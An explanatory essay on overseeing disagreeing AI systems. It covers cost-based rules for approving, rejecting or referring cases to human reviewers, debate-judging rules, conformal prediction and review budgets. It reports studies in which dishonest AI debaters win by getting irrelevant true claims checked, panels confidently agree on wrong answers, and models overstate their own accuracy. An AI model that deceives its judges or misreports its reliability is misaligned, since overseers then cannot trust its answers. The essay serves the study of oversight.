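Errors in the hospital differ in cost. Suppose that approving a faulty repair costs 10 days of staff time, rejecting a sound one costs 1 day, and a programmer who is always right needs 0.3 of a day to review it. If *p* is the probability that the repair is sound, the average costs are

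- approve: 10 × (1 − *p*),
- reject: 1 × *p*,
- refer: 0.3.

Approving has a lower expected loss than a review when 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.3, or when *p* is above 97%, and rejecting does when *p* is below 30%. The overseer should refer cases between those thresholds for review.

| Probability that the repair is sound | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Cost of a review | Best choice |
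|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Reject |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Approve |

If nobody is available to review the repair, she should approve when 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, which happens above 10/11, or about 91%. At that point approving and rejecting both cost 0.91 on average, and at any other probability one of them costs less. A review that costs more than about 0.91 is therefore never worth calling. In general, if approving a wrong answer costs *W* and rejecting a right one costs *R*, the most that a reliable review can be worth is

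*W* × *R* / (*W* + *R*).

The overseer only needs to know whether *p* is above 97%, below 30% or in between, which is easy to tell for many ties. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that she doesn't need an exact probability.

Chow's rule needs roughly correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The costs may be uncertain too. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that doesn't require costs and instead limits how often the system may abstain. This would suit a hospital that knows how many reviews its programmers can do in a week.

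Chow's rule also covers only one reason to abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the evidence leaves more than one answer open, from novelty, where the case is unlike those the system learned from. A tie mostly signals ambiguity. In a novel case, two systems may confidently agree on a wrong answer, and Chow's rule would then accept it.

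### The same ties under different rules

We can use these costs to compare the rules on the same set of disputes. Suppose the checkers are the unequal pair described earlier, where one is right 95% of the time, the other is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that half of all repairs are sound. In 100 of every 200 disputes, the stronger checker calls the repair sound, and about 89 of those repairs are sound. In the other 100, it calls the repair faulty, and about 11 of those repairs are sound.

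| Rule | Faulty repairs approved | Sound repairs rejected | Reviews | Total cost in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every repair | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Draw lots | 50 | 50 | 0 | 550 |
| Follow the stronger checker | 11 | 11 | 0 | 121 |
| Reject every repair | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Refer every repair | 0 | 0 | 200 | 60 |
| Refer if the stronger checker approves, otherwise reject | 0 | 11 | 100 | 41 |

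(For a new repair, keeping the present state or following the more cautious checker gives the same result as rejecting every repair.)

Following the stronger checker gives 22 wrong verdicts and rejecting everything gives 100, but rejecting everything does less total harm, so a designer who chose between the two rules by accuracy would pick the more harmful one. A repair that the stronger checker approves is 89% likely to be sound, just short of the 91% needed to justify approval.

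Under the rule with the lowest expected loss, the verdict after a tie depends on which checker objects. If the stronger checker objects, the repair has only an 11% chance of being sound, so the rule rejects it. The expected loss from rejecting it is 0.11, about a third of the loss assigned to a review. If the weaker checker objects, the rule refers the repair for review, because deciding without one has a higher expected loss. Referring every tie is simpler, but its expected loss is about 50% higher.

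### Reviewers who err or take too long

The programmer so far has been infallible. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes a branch of machine learning, called learning to defer, that replaces the fixed cost of abstaining with a human expert. The expert's mistakes then become part of the cost. If she is wrong with probability *e*, whether the repair is sound or faulty, a referral costs

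0.3 + *e* × [10 × (1 − *p*) + *p*].

| Reviewer's error rate | Reject below | Refer between | Approve above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% and 97% | 97% |
| 10% | 68% | 68% and 96% | 96% |
| 20% | 82% | 82% and 94% | 94% |
| 30% | 89% | 89% and 92% | 92% |

A reviewer who is wrong more than about a third of the time isn't worth consulting at this price. Even if she is wrong only 10% of the time, the overseer should reject a repair with a 50% chance of being sound without consulting her. Her approval would raise that probability to 90%, just below the 91% needed for approval, so the overseer would reject the repair whatever she said. Review is worthwhile only when the evidence is already fairly good and one more favourable opinion would be enough for approval.

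Most of this effect comes from faulty repairs that the reviewer approves. If she never approved a faulty repair but rejected one sound repair in ten, the overseer should refer between 33% and 96%, almost the same range as with a perfect reviewer. The calculation also assumes that her mistakes are independent of the systems' mistakes. If she relies on their arguments, she may repeat their errors, which would make her approval less reliable.

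Delay adds to the cost of a referral. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of abstaining that can vary by case, so the overseer can include the expected wait. Suppose the programmers can start on another repair immediately after a rejection, but each hour spent waiting for a review costs 0.1 of a day. A reliable review that takes four hours then costs 0.7 of a day in total, and she should refer only between 70% and 93%. If the review would take a little more than six hours, it would cost over 0.91 of a day, and she should decide without it.

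Harm sometimes continues while a case waits for human review. Suppose two systems disagree on Friday about whether a patient can safely keep taking a drug, and the pharmacist returns on Monday. Each day on the drug does 10 units of harm if the drug is unsafe, and each day without it does 1 unit if the drug is safe. At even odds, the average harm is 5 units a day from continuing and 0.5 from stopping. If the procedure abstains and gives no instruction, the patient will probably keep taking the drug, with an average harm of 15 units over the three days, compared with 1.5 if the patient stops.

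Abstaining is therefore a decision to leave things as they are until someone replies. A referral should include an instruction for the meantime, which the overseer can choose using the same cut-off she would use if there were no reviewer. In this example, the patient should keep taking the drug over the weekend only if it is more than 91% likely to be safe.

### Rules that must name a winner

Some procedures can't abstain, because a vote is due or because a training method requires a winner. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how well a judge can do when it must choose a winner. In their model, the judge first announces each debater's probability of winning for every possible pair of arguments. The two debaters then choose their arguments simultaneously. Each wants only to win, but the truth limits what each can argue, because the judge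 can check an argument and punish a false one.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in minimum wages went with higher or lower productivity. He recognises 200 historical periods in various countries and believes 40 of them include an increase. One of two economists can cite 32 of these to support her side and the other can cite only 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more. He has time to check four examples from each. Both can easily supply four good ones, so checking them leaves him with a tie.

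A coin toss at that point would be right half the time. He can do much better by announcing beforehand that he will be more impressed by countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit, so the criterion measures how much choice each economist had.

Heckett and Conitzer turn this idea into two general rules. The economists submit sets of four examples. The better-supported economist can form 35,960 sets, while her opponent can form only 70. If each economist knows which examples the other has, the politician can proceed as follows.

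1. Before the debate, he marks sets at random for each economist, giving every set a chance of about 0.45%.
2. For every pair of marked sets, he tosses a coin to decide which would win. He announces all the marks and results.
3. A marked set beats an unmarked one. If neither economist submits a marked set, each has an even chance of winning.

On average, the better-supported economist has about 162 marked sets and her opponent has 0.3. The opponent usually has none and loses. If the opponent does have one, the better-supported economist needs only one marked set that beats it, and each of hers has an even chance of doing so. Heckett and Conitzer show that a rule of this kind can limit the politician's error to 0.0035%.

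Their bound for such debates depends on *r*, the ratio of the fewest arguments the right side ever has to the most the wrong side ever has. As *r* grows, the smallest possible error falls faster than any fixed power of 1/*r*.

If the economists don't know each other's examples, neither can search for a set that beats the other's. The politician can then rank all the sets for both economists at random, announce the ranking and let the higher-ranked submission win. Each economist does best by submitting her highest-ranked set. If the right side has *w* possible arguments and the wrong side has *l*, the wrong side holds the highest-ranked one with probability

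*l* / (*w* + *l*).

For sets of four this is 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If he asked each economist for a single example, it would be 8/40, or 20%. Asking for four examples at once raises the advantage from 4 to 1 to more than 500 to 1. This error falls only in proportion to 1/*r*. Heckett and Conitzer prove that no method can do much better in general, because in some debates of this kind every rule has an error of at least 1/(2*r*).

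Chance can also improve a rule when neither side has so many arguments. Heckett and Conitzer construct a small debate in which some arguments beat others in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A rule that settles certain pairs with a fair coin has an error of 5%, while every rule that names a definite winner for each pair has an error of at least 5.6%. A coin flip is therefore easier to defend as part of a rule that the debaters know in advance than as a way to settle the debate after they have finished.

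Extra arguments don't always help the right side. In another of their examples, each debater has one argument, the right side's argument always beats the wrong side's, and the judge makes no errors. If the right side gains two more arguments, it can no longer tell from its own arguments which one its opponent has, and every rule has an error of at least one sixth.

Finding the best rule for a given debate is hard. A computer can calculate the error of a proposed rule in time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the debate's description. But deciding whether a perfect rule exists, one under which the right side always wins, is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked in every case would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. A designer can still use marking or ranking, since neither requires the best rule. However, the full rule for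 the wage debate is a table of about 65 million rows and 65 million columns, and the guarantees assume that both economists respond to it perfectly.

The larger limitation is that these rules identify the side with more arguments to choose from, which isn't always the right one. In the earlier bridge example, Alice had 99 correct steps to show the judge, while Bob knew the design was unsafe but had no specific fault to point to. These rules would favour Alice. They suit questions like the politician's, where the answer depends on counting many separate pieces of evidence, but they would be dangerous for a proof that one hidden error can invalidate.

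### What forbidding abstention costs and gains

In the hospital example, the overseer loses nothing by forbidding referral when a repair is less than 30% or more than 97% likely to be sound, because she wouldn't have referred it anyway. She loses the most by forbidding it at 91%, where either verdict loses 0.91 days on average and a reliable review would have lost 0.3. Over the 200 disputes, the best rule without referral loses 100 days and the best rule with it loses 41. If the reviewer is wrong more than a third of the time, the overseer loses nothing by forbidding referral.

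The loss is harder to calculate for disputes about values, where a forced verdict hides a choice that a person ought to make.

In return, she gets an answer to every question by the deadline and spends nothing on reviewers. A system that expects to lose also can't escape defeat by prolonging the dispute until it counts as a tie. These advantages matter more in training than in a single irreversible decision.

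A designer who allows referral can still measure its value. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* mentions the counterfactual score, which is the accuracy a system would have had if it could not abstain. To estimate the equivalent for ties, she can have the procedure, before each referral, record the verdict it would otherwise have given, hide it from the reviewer, and later compare it with the outcome. If the hidden verdicts would have cost the hospital less than the reviews and the reviewers' mistakes did, she is referring too many ties.

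## Setting the threshold for referral

The hospital's overseer could decide whether to approve, reject or refer a repair because she knew how likely it was to be sound. In practice she would have only a disagreement measure, such as a vote split or the systems' average probability for the leading answer, and a value of 0.97 may not mean a 97% chance of being right. She needs past cases with known answers to find the value at which a case should go to a person.

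An overseer could avoid setting a threshold by letting the systems decide when to ask for help, but models differ widely in how readily they ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated the accuracy at which each of several models hands over half of its cases. It was about 54% for Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini, and above 91% for four others, including GPT-5-nano. An overseer who replaced one model with another, even from the same family, could therefore change her referral rate drastically without meaning to. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

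### Error against answer rate

To choose a cut-off, the overseer sorts the labelled cases from most to least confident. For each possible cut-off, she calculates the answer rate and the share of answers that are wrong. She then plots the share of wrong answers against the answer rate. This curve, called the risk–coverage curve in technical papers, normally rises as the procedure answers more of the doubtful cases.

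Suppose she has 200 labelled contract clauses and uses the pooled probability of the leading answer.

| Lowest pooled probability accepted | Answered | Wrong | Answer rate | Error rate | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 1 | 40% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 110 | 3 | 55% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.80 | 140 | 7 | 70% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.70 | 160 | 13 | 80% | 8.1% | 11.6% |
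| No cut-off | 200 | 36 | 100% | 18.0% | 22.0% |

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, choose the most permissive cut-off whose observed error rate is within the limit. With a limit of 5%, the cut-off is 0.80 and the procedure answers 70% of cases.

If the overseer has no fixed limit but knows how much worse a missed error is than a review, she can choose the cut-off with the lowest total loss on the labelled cases, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does for content moderation. If a missed error is as bad as ten reviews, and reviewers are always right, the best cut-off in the table is 0.90. Its 90 reviews and three missed errors give a loss equal to 120 reviews, compared with 130 for the cut-offs on either side.

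A vote gives few cut-offs to choose from. Five systems answering yes or no can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the curve has three points. Wawer and Chudziak decided in advance to require four votes out of five. They then used 200 labelled items to set a second cut-off, based on how similar the copies' written justifications were.

The observed error rate can also be lower than the true rate by chance. Seven errors in 140 answers is plausible even if the true rate is 8%. The last column of the table therefore gives the highest true rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 10% of the time. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) bases its rule on this bound. The rule starts at the strictest cut-off, loosens it step by step, and stops before the bound exceeds the limit. Here it would stop at 0.95, because the bound at 0.90 is already 6%, so the answer rate would fall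 from 70% to 40%.

More labelled cases would reduce that loss. Even if the accepted cases contained no errors, the overseer would need 45 of them to support a 5% limit and 230 to support a 1% limit.

Jung and colleagues tested the rule on AI judges that chose the better of two texts, counting a choice as an error if it differed from the human majority's. Cheap judges went first, and cases where their confidence was too low went to stronger judges. The procedure abstained if the strongest judge's confidence was also too low. The researchers split the data at random 1,000 times, each time using 500 cases to set the confidence cut-offs.

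| How they set the cut-off | Summaries, target 90% agreement | Chatbot replies, target 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Take GPT-4's own probability at face value | 42.0% of runs met the target | 0.1% |
| Use GPT-4's observed error rate | 47.5% | 54.4% |
| Use the bound, with several judges | 90.8% | 91.0% |

The obvious rule, which sets the cut-off right at the limit, missed its target about half the time, as one would expect. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current judges, but the statistical problem is the same for any model. Answer rates were similar with and without the bound (55.7% and 57.7% on summaries), although using several judges may have helped. People also disagreed more about the cases on which the procedure abstained. On average, 81.5% of annotators shared the majority view in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the cases it decided.

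*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same caution to an AI judge that passes doubtful items to a stronger one. It compares choosing the cut-off by the average loss of accuracy with choosing it by a pessimistic estimate of that loss. The cautious version requires

*d* − 1.645 × *s* / √*n* ≥ −0.02,

where *d* is the average change in accuracy, *s* its standard deviation across items and *n* the number of labelled items. If the measured loss is one percentage point and *s* is 0.3, the overseer needs about 2,400 labelled items to show that the true loss is within two points.

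### Why good ranking can fail at a strict limit

More labelled cases don't help if the measure can't detect some errors. Suppose a panel gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. Measure A gives 160 of the wrong answers a higher warning score than any right answer, but scatters the other 40 evenly among the 800 right ones. Measure B mixes all 200 wrong answers evenly with 160 right ones and gives the remaining 640 right answers lower warning scores. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, so by that standard they rank right and wrong answers equally well.

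| Answer rate | Error rate with measure A | Error rate with measure B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 84% | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| 64% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0% |

Measure A is much better for an overseer who can accept a 5% error rate. But it is useless if her limit is 2%, because even its most confident answers are wrong about 4.8% of the time.

Phillips and colleagues tested four small language models and found that entropy measures can fail in this way, depending on the model. One measure, semantic entropy, samples several answers from a model, groups them by meaning and measures how much they vary. It had a respectable AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen3-4B on trivia questions. But the model repeated many wrong answers so consistently that they scored zero, the same as many right answers, so no cut-off could separate those wrong answers from the right ones.

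On biomedical questions, entropy measures couldn't bring Ministral-8B's error rate below 15% unless the model answered almost no questions. When Phillips and colleagues set the cut-off to meet a strict error target, the actual error rate stayed well above that target. Adding a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right, lowered the error rate. The probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals. The study tested only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may have the problem to a different degree.

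Wrong consensus also limits how far a disagreement threshold can reduce a panel's error rate. If the systems confidently agree on some false answers, an overseer can tighten the threshold until nearly every case goes to human review and still accept those answers.

### Building a set of candidate answers

In the debates between three models described earlier, Wang and colleagues tried to catch wrong consensus with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of candidate answers. The method has a coverage guarantee, meaning that the set contains the right answer at a stated rate.

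1. Average the three models' probabilities for each possible answer, after a round chosen in advance.
2. Give each labelled case a score of 1 minus the pooled probability of its correct answer. The score is high when the panel thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Choose a miss rate α, the share of future cases in which the set may lack the right answer. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
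4. For a new case, keep every answer whose pooled probability is at least 1 − *q*.
5. If one answer remains, act on it. If several remain, refer the case with the list of candidates. If none remains, send it for full review.

Ten labelled cases are enough to set the referral threshold by hand. Suppose the question is always whether a contract requires 30, 60 or 90 days' notice.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
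|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probability of the right answer | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

With a miss rate of 20%, the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth score is 0.62, so the procedure keeps every answer with a pooled probability of at least 0.38.

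If the new case is of the same kind as the ten labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 places among theirs. In nine of those places it is no higher than the ninth score, so the set contains the right answer at least 9/11 of the time, or about 82%. This guarantee doesn't require the models' probabilities to be accurate. For a miss rate of 5%, the cutoff would be the 11th score, but there are only ten, so the procedure would have to keep every answer. Avoiding this takes at least 19 labelled cases for a 5% miss rate and at least 99 for a 1% rate.

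| Pooled probabilities for 30, 60 and 90 days | Candidates | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 30 days | Act |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 30 and 60 days | Refer |
| 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | None | Full review |
| 0.42, 0.30, 0.28 | 30 days | Act |

The second row is the divided panel from the earlier notice-period example. The hesitant panel's case would also go to a reviewer, even though its members all favoured 30 days, each with a probability of 0.6. The last row shows a weakness in the procedure, which acts on an answer that the panel gives only a 42% chance because no other answer reaches 0.38. The guarantee covers how often the set contains the right answer, not how often a single remaining candidate is right.

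### What the sets caught

Wang and colleagues used half of the questions in each subject to set the threshold and the other half to test it. At a miss rate of 5%, the final-round sets led to referral in 81.9% of the 586 cases where the models had agreed on a wrong answer and 31.9% of the 3,434 cases where they had agreed on the right one.

| Subject | Pooled probability needed to stay in the set | Wrong consensus referred | Correct consensus referred | Questions settled automatically |
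|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.5% | 88.0% | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Law | 0.3% | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.2% |
| Chemistry | 1.0% | 82.5% | 18.8% | 78.8% |
| Physics | 2.7% | 70.7% | 8.4% | 87.2% |
| Mathematics | 26% | 11.4% | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Economics | 2.0% | 62.0% | 26.5% | 73.9% |
| Health | 0.8% | 88.1% | 69.3% | 34.2% |
| Psychology | 1.7% | 91.2% | 43.3% | 54.1% |

(The last column comes from a variant that stops the debate as soon as only one candidate remains.)

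In law, an answer needs a pooled probability of only 0.3% to stay in the set. Even when models agree on one answer, they usually give another at least that much, so the procedure referred nearly every question, whether the models were right or wrong, and settled only 6.2%. Raising the miss rate from 5% to 10% increased that to 20.9%. At the 5% rate, 90% of the answers settled before the last round were right, compared with 67.9% when the debate stopped at unanimity, but the 90% is based on only about 30 questions.

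In mathematics, by contrast, the panel was already right 94% of the time, so a set containing only its leading answer almost meets a 95% target. The procedure therefore needed to refer few answers to meet the target, and it caught four of the 35 wrong consensuses. To catch errors from a panel this accurate, the overseer has to set the miss rate well below the panel's error rate.

But she can't simply set it at 1%. Debate makes models more confident, and when they are confidently wrong, the right answer gets a pooled probability near zero. At a 1% miss rate, the threshold depends on roughly the worst one in a hundred labelled cases, so an answer with almost no support can stay in the set. In law, the average set held 9.2 of the ten options after a single exchange, and the procedure settled no questions. In health, it settled 2.4% of them. The guarantee still held, because a set of all ten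 options always contains the right one, but such a set doesn't help a reviewer.

### Comparing triggers

Wang and colleagues also tried simpler rules on the same debates. One refers a question if the leading answer's pooled probability is below 95%. Two others use labelled cases to choose a cut-off, one for that probability and the other for the pooled entropy. The table also includes the two rules that use only votes, with figures calculated from the study's counts.

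| Refer if | Wrong consensus referred | Correct consensus referred | All questions referred, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models still disagree at the end | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| The models' first answers differ | 80.0% | 39% or more | 47% |
| The set has several candidates | 81.9% | 31.9% | 41% |
| The leading probability is below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% | 37% |
| The leading probability is below a tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% | 42% |
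| The entropy is above a tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 35.1% | 44% |

(The last four totals assume that each rule also refers all 138 questions on which the three models were not unanimous at the end.)

The rules all catch almost the same share of wrong consensus, except the one that refers only questions on which the models still disagree at the end. The others differ more in how many reviews they require, and the plain 95% cut-off, which uses no labelled cases, requires the fewest. It also did much better in mathematics, where it caught 21 of the 35 wrong consensuses while also referring about 40 correct ones. In chemistry, the candidate sets did better than the tuned cut-offs. They caught 82.5% of wrong consensus, compared with 61.9% for entropy, but also referred more correct answers.

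I would start with a simple cut-off on the pooled probability and test it on labelled cases. Candidate sets are worth the extra work when someone requires a formal guarantee or when a short list would help the reviewer, as it may with ten options. On a yes/no question, a list of both answers shows only that the procedure abstained.

Referring every first-round dispute requires the most reviews but no debate. With three models, four rounds take 12 model calls per question, compared with three for the first answers alone. The plain cut-off saves about 440 reviews compared with the first-round rule but uses about 37,000 more calls, or 85 per review saved. A specialist's review almost certainly costs more than 85 calls, so debate is better value where reviewers are scarce.

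### Limits of the guarantee

A coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. If 80% of cases are easy, and the sets contain the right answer in 99% of those but only 79% of the hard ones, overall coverage is still 95%. Wang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each subject, so high coverage in mathematics can't make up for low coverage in law, but easy and hard questions within a subject still share one threshold. When they replaced one of the three models, coverage in physics was between 90.5% and 92.6%, below the 95% target.

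The guarantee also holds only for a round chosen in advance. A procedure that acts as soon as one candidate remains could act on a wrong one in any of several rounds, and the guarantee for each round doesn't cover the chance of error across all of them. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that allows early stopping. The overseer sets the largest share of all cases in which the procedure may act wrongly. After each round, the procedure looks up past debates in which the leading answer had a similar pooled probability and a similar lead over the next one. It takes the share of those debates in which the leading answer was right, subtracts allowances for differences between the debates and for chance, and acts if the result is high enough.

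These allowances make strict limits hard to meet. In the paper's main experiments, each comparison uses at most 512 past debates, which makes the allowance for chance nearly 8 percentage points. The procedure therefore can't certify an answer as more than about 92% likely to be right, even if the leading answer was right in all 512. The paper reserves another five points for other failures, so every case would be referred if the overseer declared a limit below about 13%. On the tasks where the method acted often, wrong actions came to only 9% to 12% of the declared limit. Simple thresholds tuned for each task gave similar results. The method's advantage is that the overseer can state her limit before deployment. However, the guarantee depends on assumptions about how alike the debates are, and tests can refute those assumptions but not confirm them.

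Finally, future cases have to resemble the labelled ones. A new model version, a changed prompt or a run of harder contracts can break the guarantee without changing anything in the overseer's record. Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of this by setting thresholds on texts from some models and applying them to texts from others. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of runs. An overseer can check for larger changes by regularly having someone label a random sample of recent cases. The sample has to include cases the procedure settled without referral, because the threshold was supposed to prevent errors in those cases.

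### Working from a fixed number of reviews

Many overseers have no error limit to start from, only a few reviewers with limited time, so the threshold depends on how many answers those reviewers can check. If they can check 50 of the day's 400 answers, the procedure sends them the 50 with the lowest confidence, and the threshold is the score of the fiftieth. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that the scores only need to rank the answers well. They don't have to be accurate probabilities, because any change that preserves their order selects the same cases. If several cases tie at the cut-off, the procedure chooses among them at random. Ties will be frequent if the score is a vote split. If answers must go out one at a time, the overseer can use a cut-off from recent days instead.

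*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates the severity of network security alerts using two conventional classifiers, not language models. When the classifiers disagree, the system takes the more severe rating. When both rate an alert as normal but their pooled entropy is above 0.10, an analyst must review it. The researchers chose 0.10 because it flags about 6.8% of alerts, which they considered a plausible workload.

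The researchers could not rely on disagreement alone because the classifiers agreed in 1,625 of the 1,793 cases where the system rated an alert too low. This proportion is so high partly because the system took the more severe rating when the classifiers disagreed, which had already fixed most such errors in those cases. When the researchers strengthened one classifier, disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of alerts, and the share of errors made in agreement rose from 55.5% to 57.2%. A trigger based on disagreement will therefore send reviewers fewer cases as the systems improve, and the overseer can use the spare reviews to check cases where the systems agree.

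Confidence scores are a poor way to choose which of those cases to check. In tests on financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that checking 20% of answers caught 7% to 25% of a model's confident errors when the answers were chosen using scores based on its output, and 26% to 40% when they were chosen using probes of its internal states. Choosing at random would catch 20%. An overseer without access to those states can pick some of the answers she checks at random, which also gives her the labelled cases she needs to update the threshold.

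The answer most likely to be wrong isn't always the best one to review, either. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

*r* × *c* × *h* / *q*,

where *r* is the estimated risk of error, *c* is how easily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is the harm it would do and *q* is the cost of the review. Suppose one answer has a 90% risk of overstating a study's conclusions, with a correctability of 0.09, and another has a 60% risk of containing a wrong number that the reviewer can look up, with a correctability of 1. If harm and cost are equal, their values are 0.08 and 0.6, so the wrong number comes first.

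Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity for 144 reviews. Even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 errors, or 60%, unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% and ranking by review value left 60.0%, so the two methods found almost the same number of errors. But the evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors found by review value, compared with about 43 of those found by risk.

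The improvement came at the expense of the errors that are hardest to correct. In one run the researchers examined in detail, the queue included none of the 60 answers that overstated their scope, although the researchers had rated those as more harmful than wrong numbers. The researchers planted the errors and assigned the correctability values themselves, so the results show what such a ranking could do but don't show what human reviewers achieve. The measure also excludes the benefit of blocking a wrong answer without correcting it. If a reviewer can stop a doubtful repair from going live, the overseer should give less weight to how easily it could be fixed.

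A fixed review budget controls the workload, but the error rate still varies with the difficulty of the cases, so the overseer has to check whether the budget is large enough to keep errors within her limit. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, a budget of 10% of the questions would have allowed 416 reviews. Even if every reviewed question had had a wrong consensus, 170 wrong answers would have remained among the 3,742 that nobody reviewed, an error rate of 4.5%. No threshold could have met a 2% limit at that capacity, so an overseer with that limit would have needed more reviewers, better systems or fewer questions.

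## Settling a tie and handing it to a person

Reviewers' time is scarce, so the overseer should first see whether the tie can be settled using less of it. She can let the systems argue for another round, ask a third system, find a narrower question that somebody can check, or have the systems work together to find out why they disagree. Any of these can turn a tie into agreement on a wrong answer, so she should keep the record of the original dispute whichever she tries.

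### Another round or another system

Another round of debate seldom helps if the systems only repeat themselves. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. In some runs the judge read the solution and one message from a critic, and in others it also read later rebuttals. For the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. These models had no training in debate, and trained ones might make better use of the later rounds. For now, an extra round makes most sense when there is something new to add, such as a document that neither system had seen.

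A third system can help even when it can't settle the case. Suppose the hospital's two checkers are equally accurate and their disagreement leaves a 50% chance that the repair is sound. A third, independent system that is right 80% of the time raises this chance to 80% if it approves and lowers it to 20% if it objects. With the earlier costs, the overseer should reject a repair if the chance is below 30% and refer it if the chance is between 30% and 97%. So she can reject the repairs that the third system objects to and refer only the rest, which halves the number of reviews.

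But disputed cases tend to be harder than average. If the third system is right only 60% of the time on them, its answer moves the probability to 60% or 40%, and she has to refer the repair either way. She should measure that system's accuracy on past disputes before using it, because its overall accuracy will usually be higher.

### A narrower question

A tie over a large question sometimes depends on a small one that somebody can answer. In the notice-period case, two systems ended up disagreeing about whether anybody had signed an amendment, which the overseer can check by reading the contract. But a badly chosen check can do harm, as a small 2026 experiment found.

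Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated 106 questions about invented countries, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong answer. Both debaters could read a description of the countries, but the judge could not. In some runs, the judge could ask another copy of the model a few yes/no questions about whether the description supported a statement. Each setting had 318 debates, three per question, except the last, which had 39.

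| Checks allowed | Dishonest wins, judge with 70 billion parameters | Dishonest wins, judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The judges made new errors for different reasons. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors followed a wrong "no" from the checking model about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the checking model should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors came from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. After confirming the statement, the judge wrongly concluded that this debater had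 the better case.

A better checking model would prevent some of the larger judge's errors. The smaller judge's mistake is harder to fix, and people make it too. An overseer can guard against it by estimating, before she runs a check, how likely a "yes" would be if one side were right and how likely it would be if the other were. If the check returns "yes", she multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities.

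Suppose the hospital can try the repair on a copy of its appointment list. A sound repair passes this trial 95% of the time and a faulty one 10% of the time. Passing multiplies even odds by 9.5, which raises the probability that the repair is sound from 50% to about 90%. Suppose system A instead points out that the repair is shorter than the code it replaces. That could be just as true of a faulty repair, so confirming it leaves the odds unchanged. If the overseer has both systems state in advance what each result would mean, she can discard irrelevant checks before anyone runs them. She should also treat "not addressed" as no result, since it counts against neither side.

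### Looking for the source of the disagreement

Debaters trying to win have little reason to admit where their case is weakest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried a procedure based on human mediation, in which two AI systems try to find the truth together. They look for the crux, the premise, step of reasoning or smaller question that their disagreement depends on.

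1. Each system answers alone and gives its argument.
2. Each reads the other's argument, identifies the crux and reconsiders how confident it is.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

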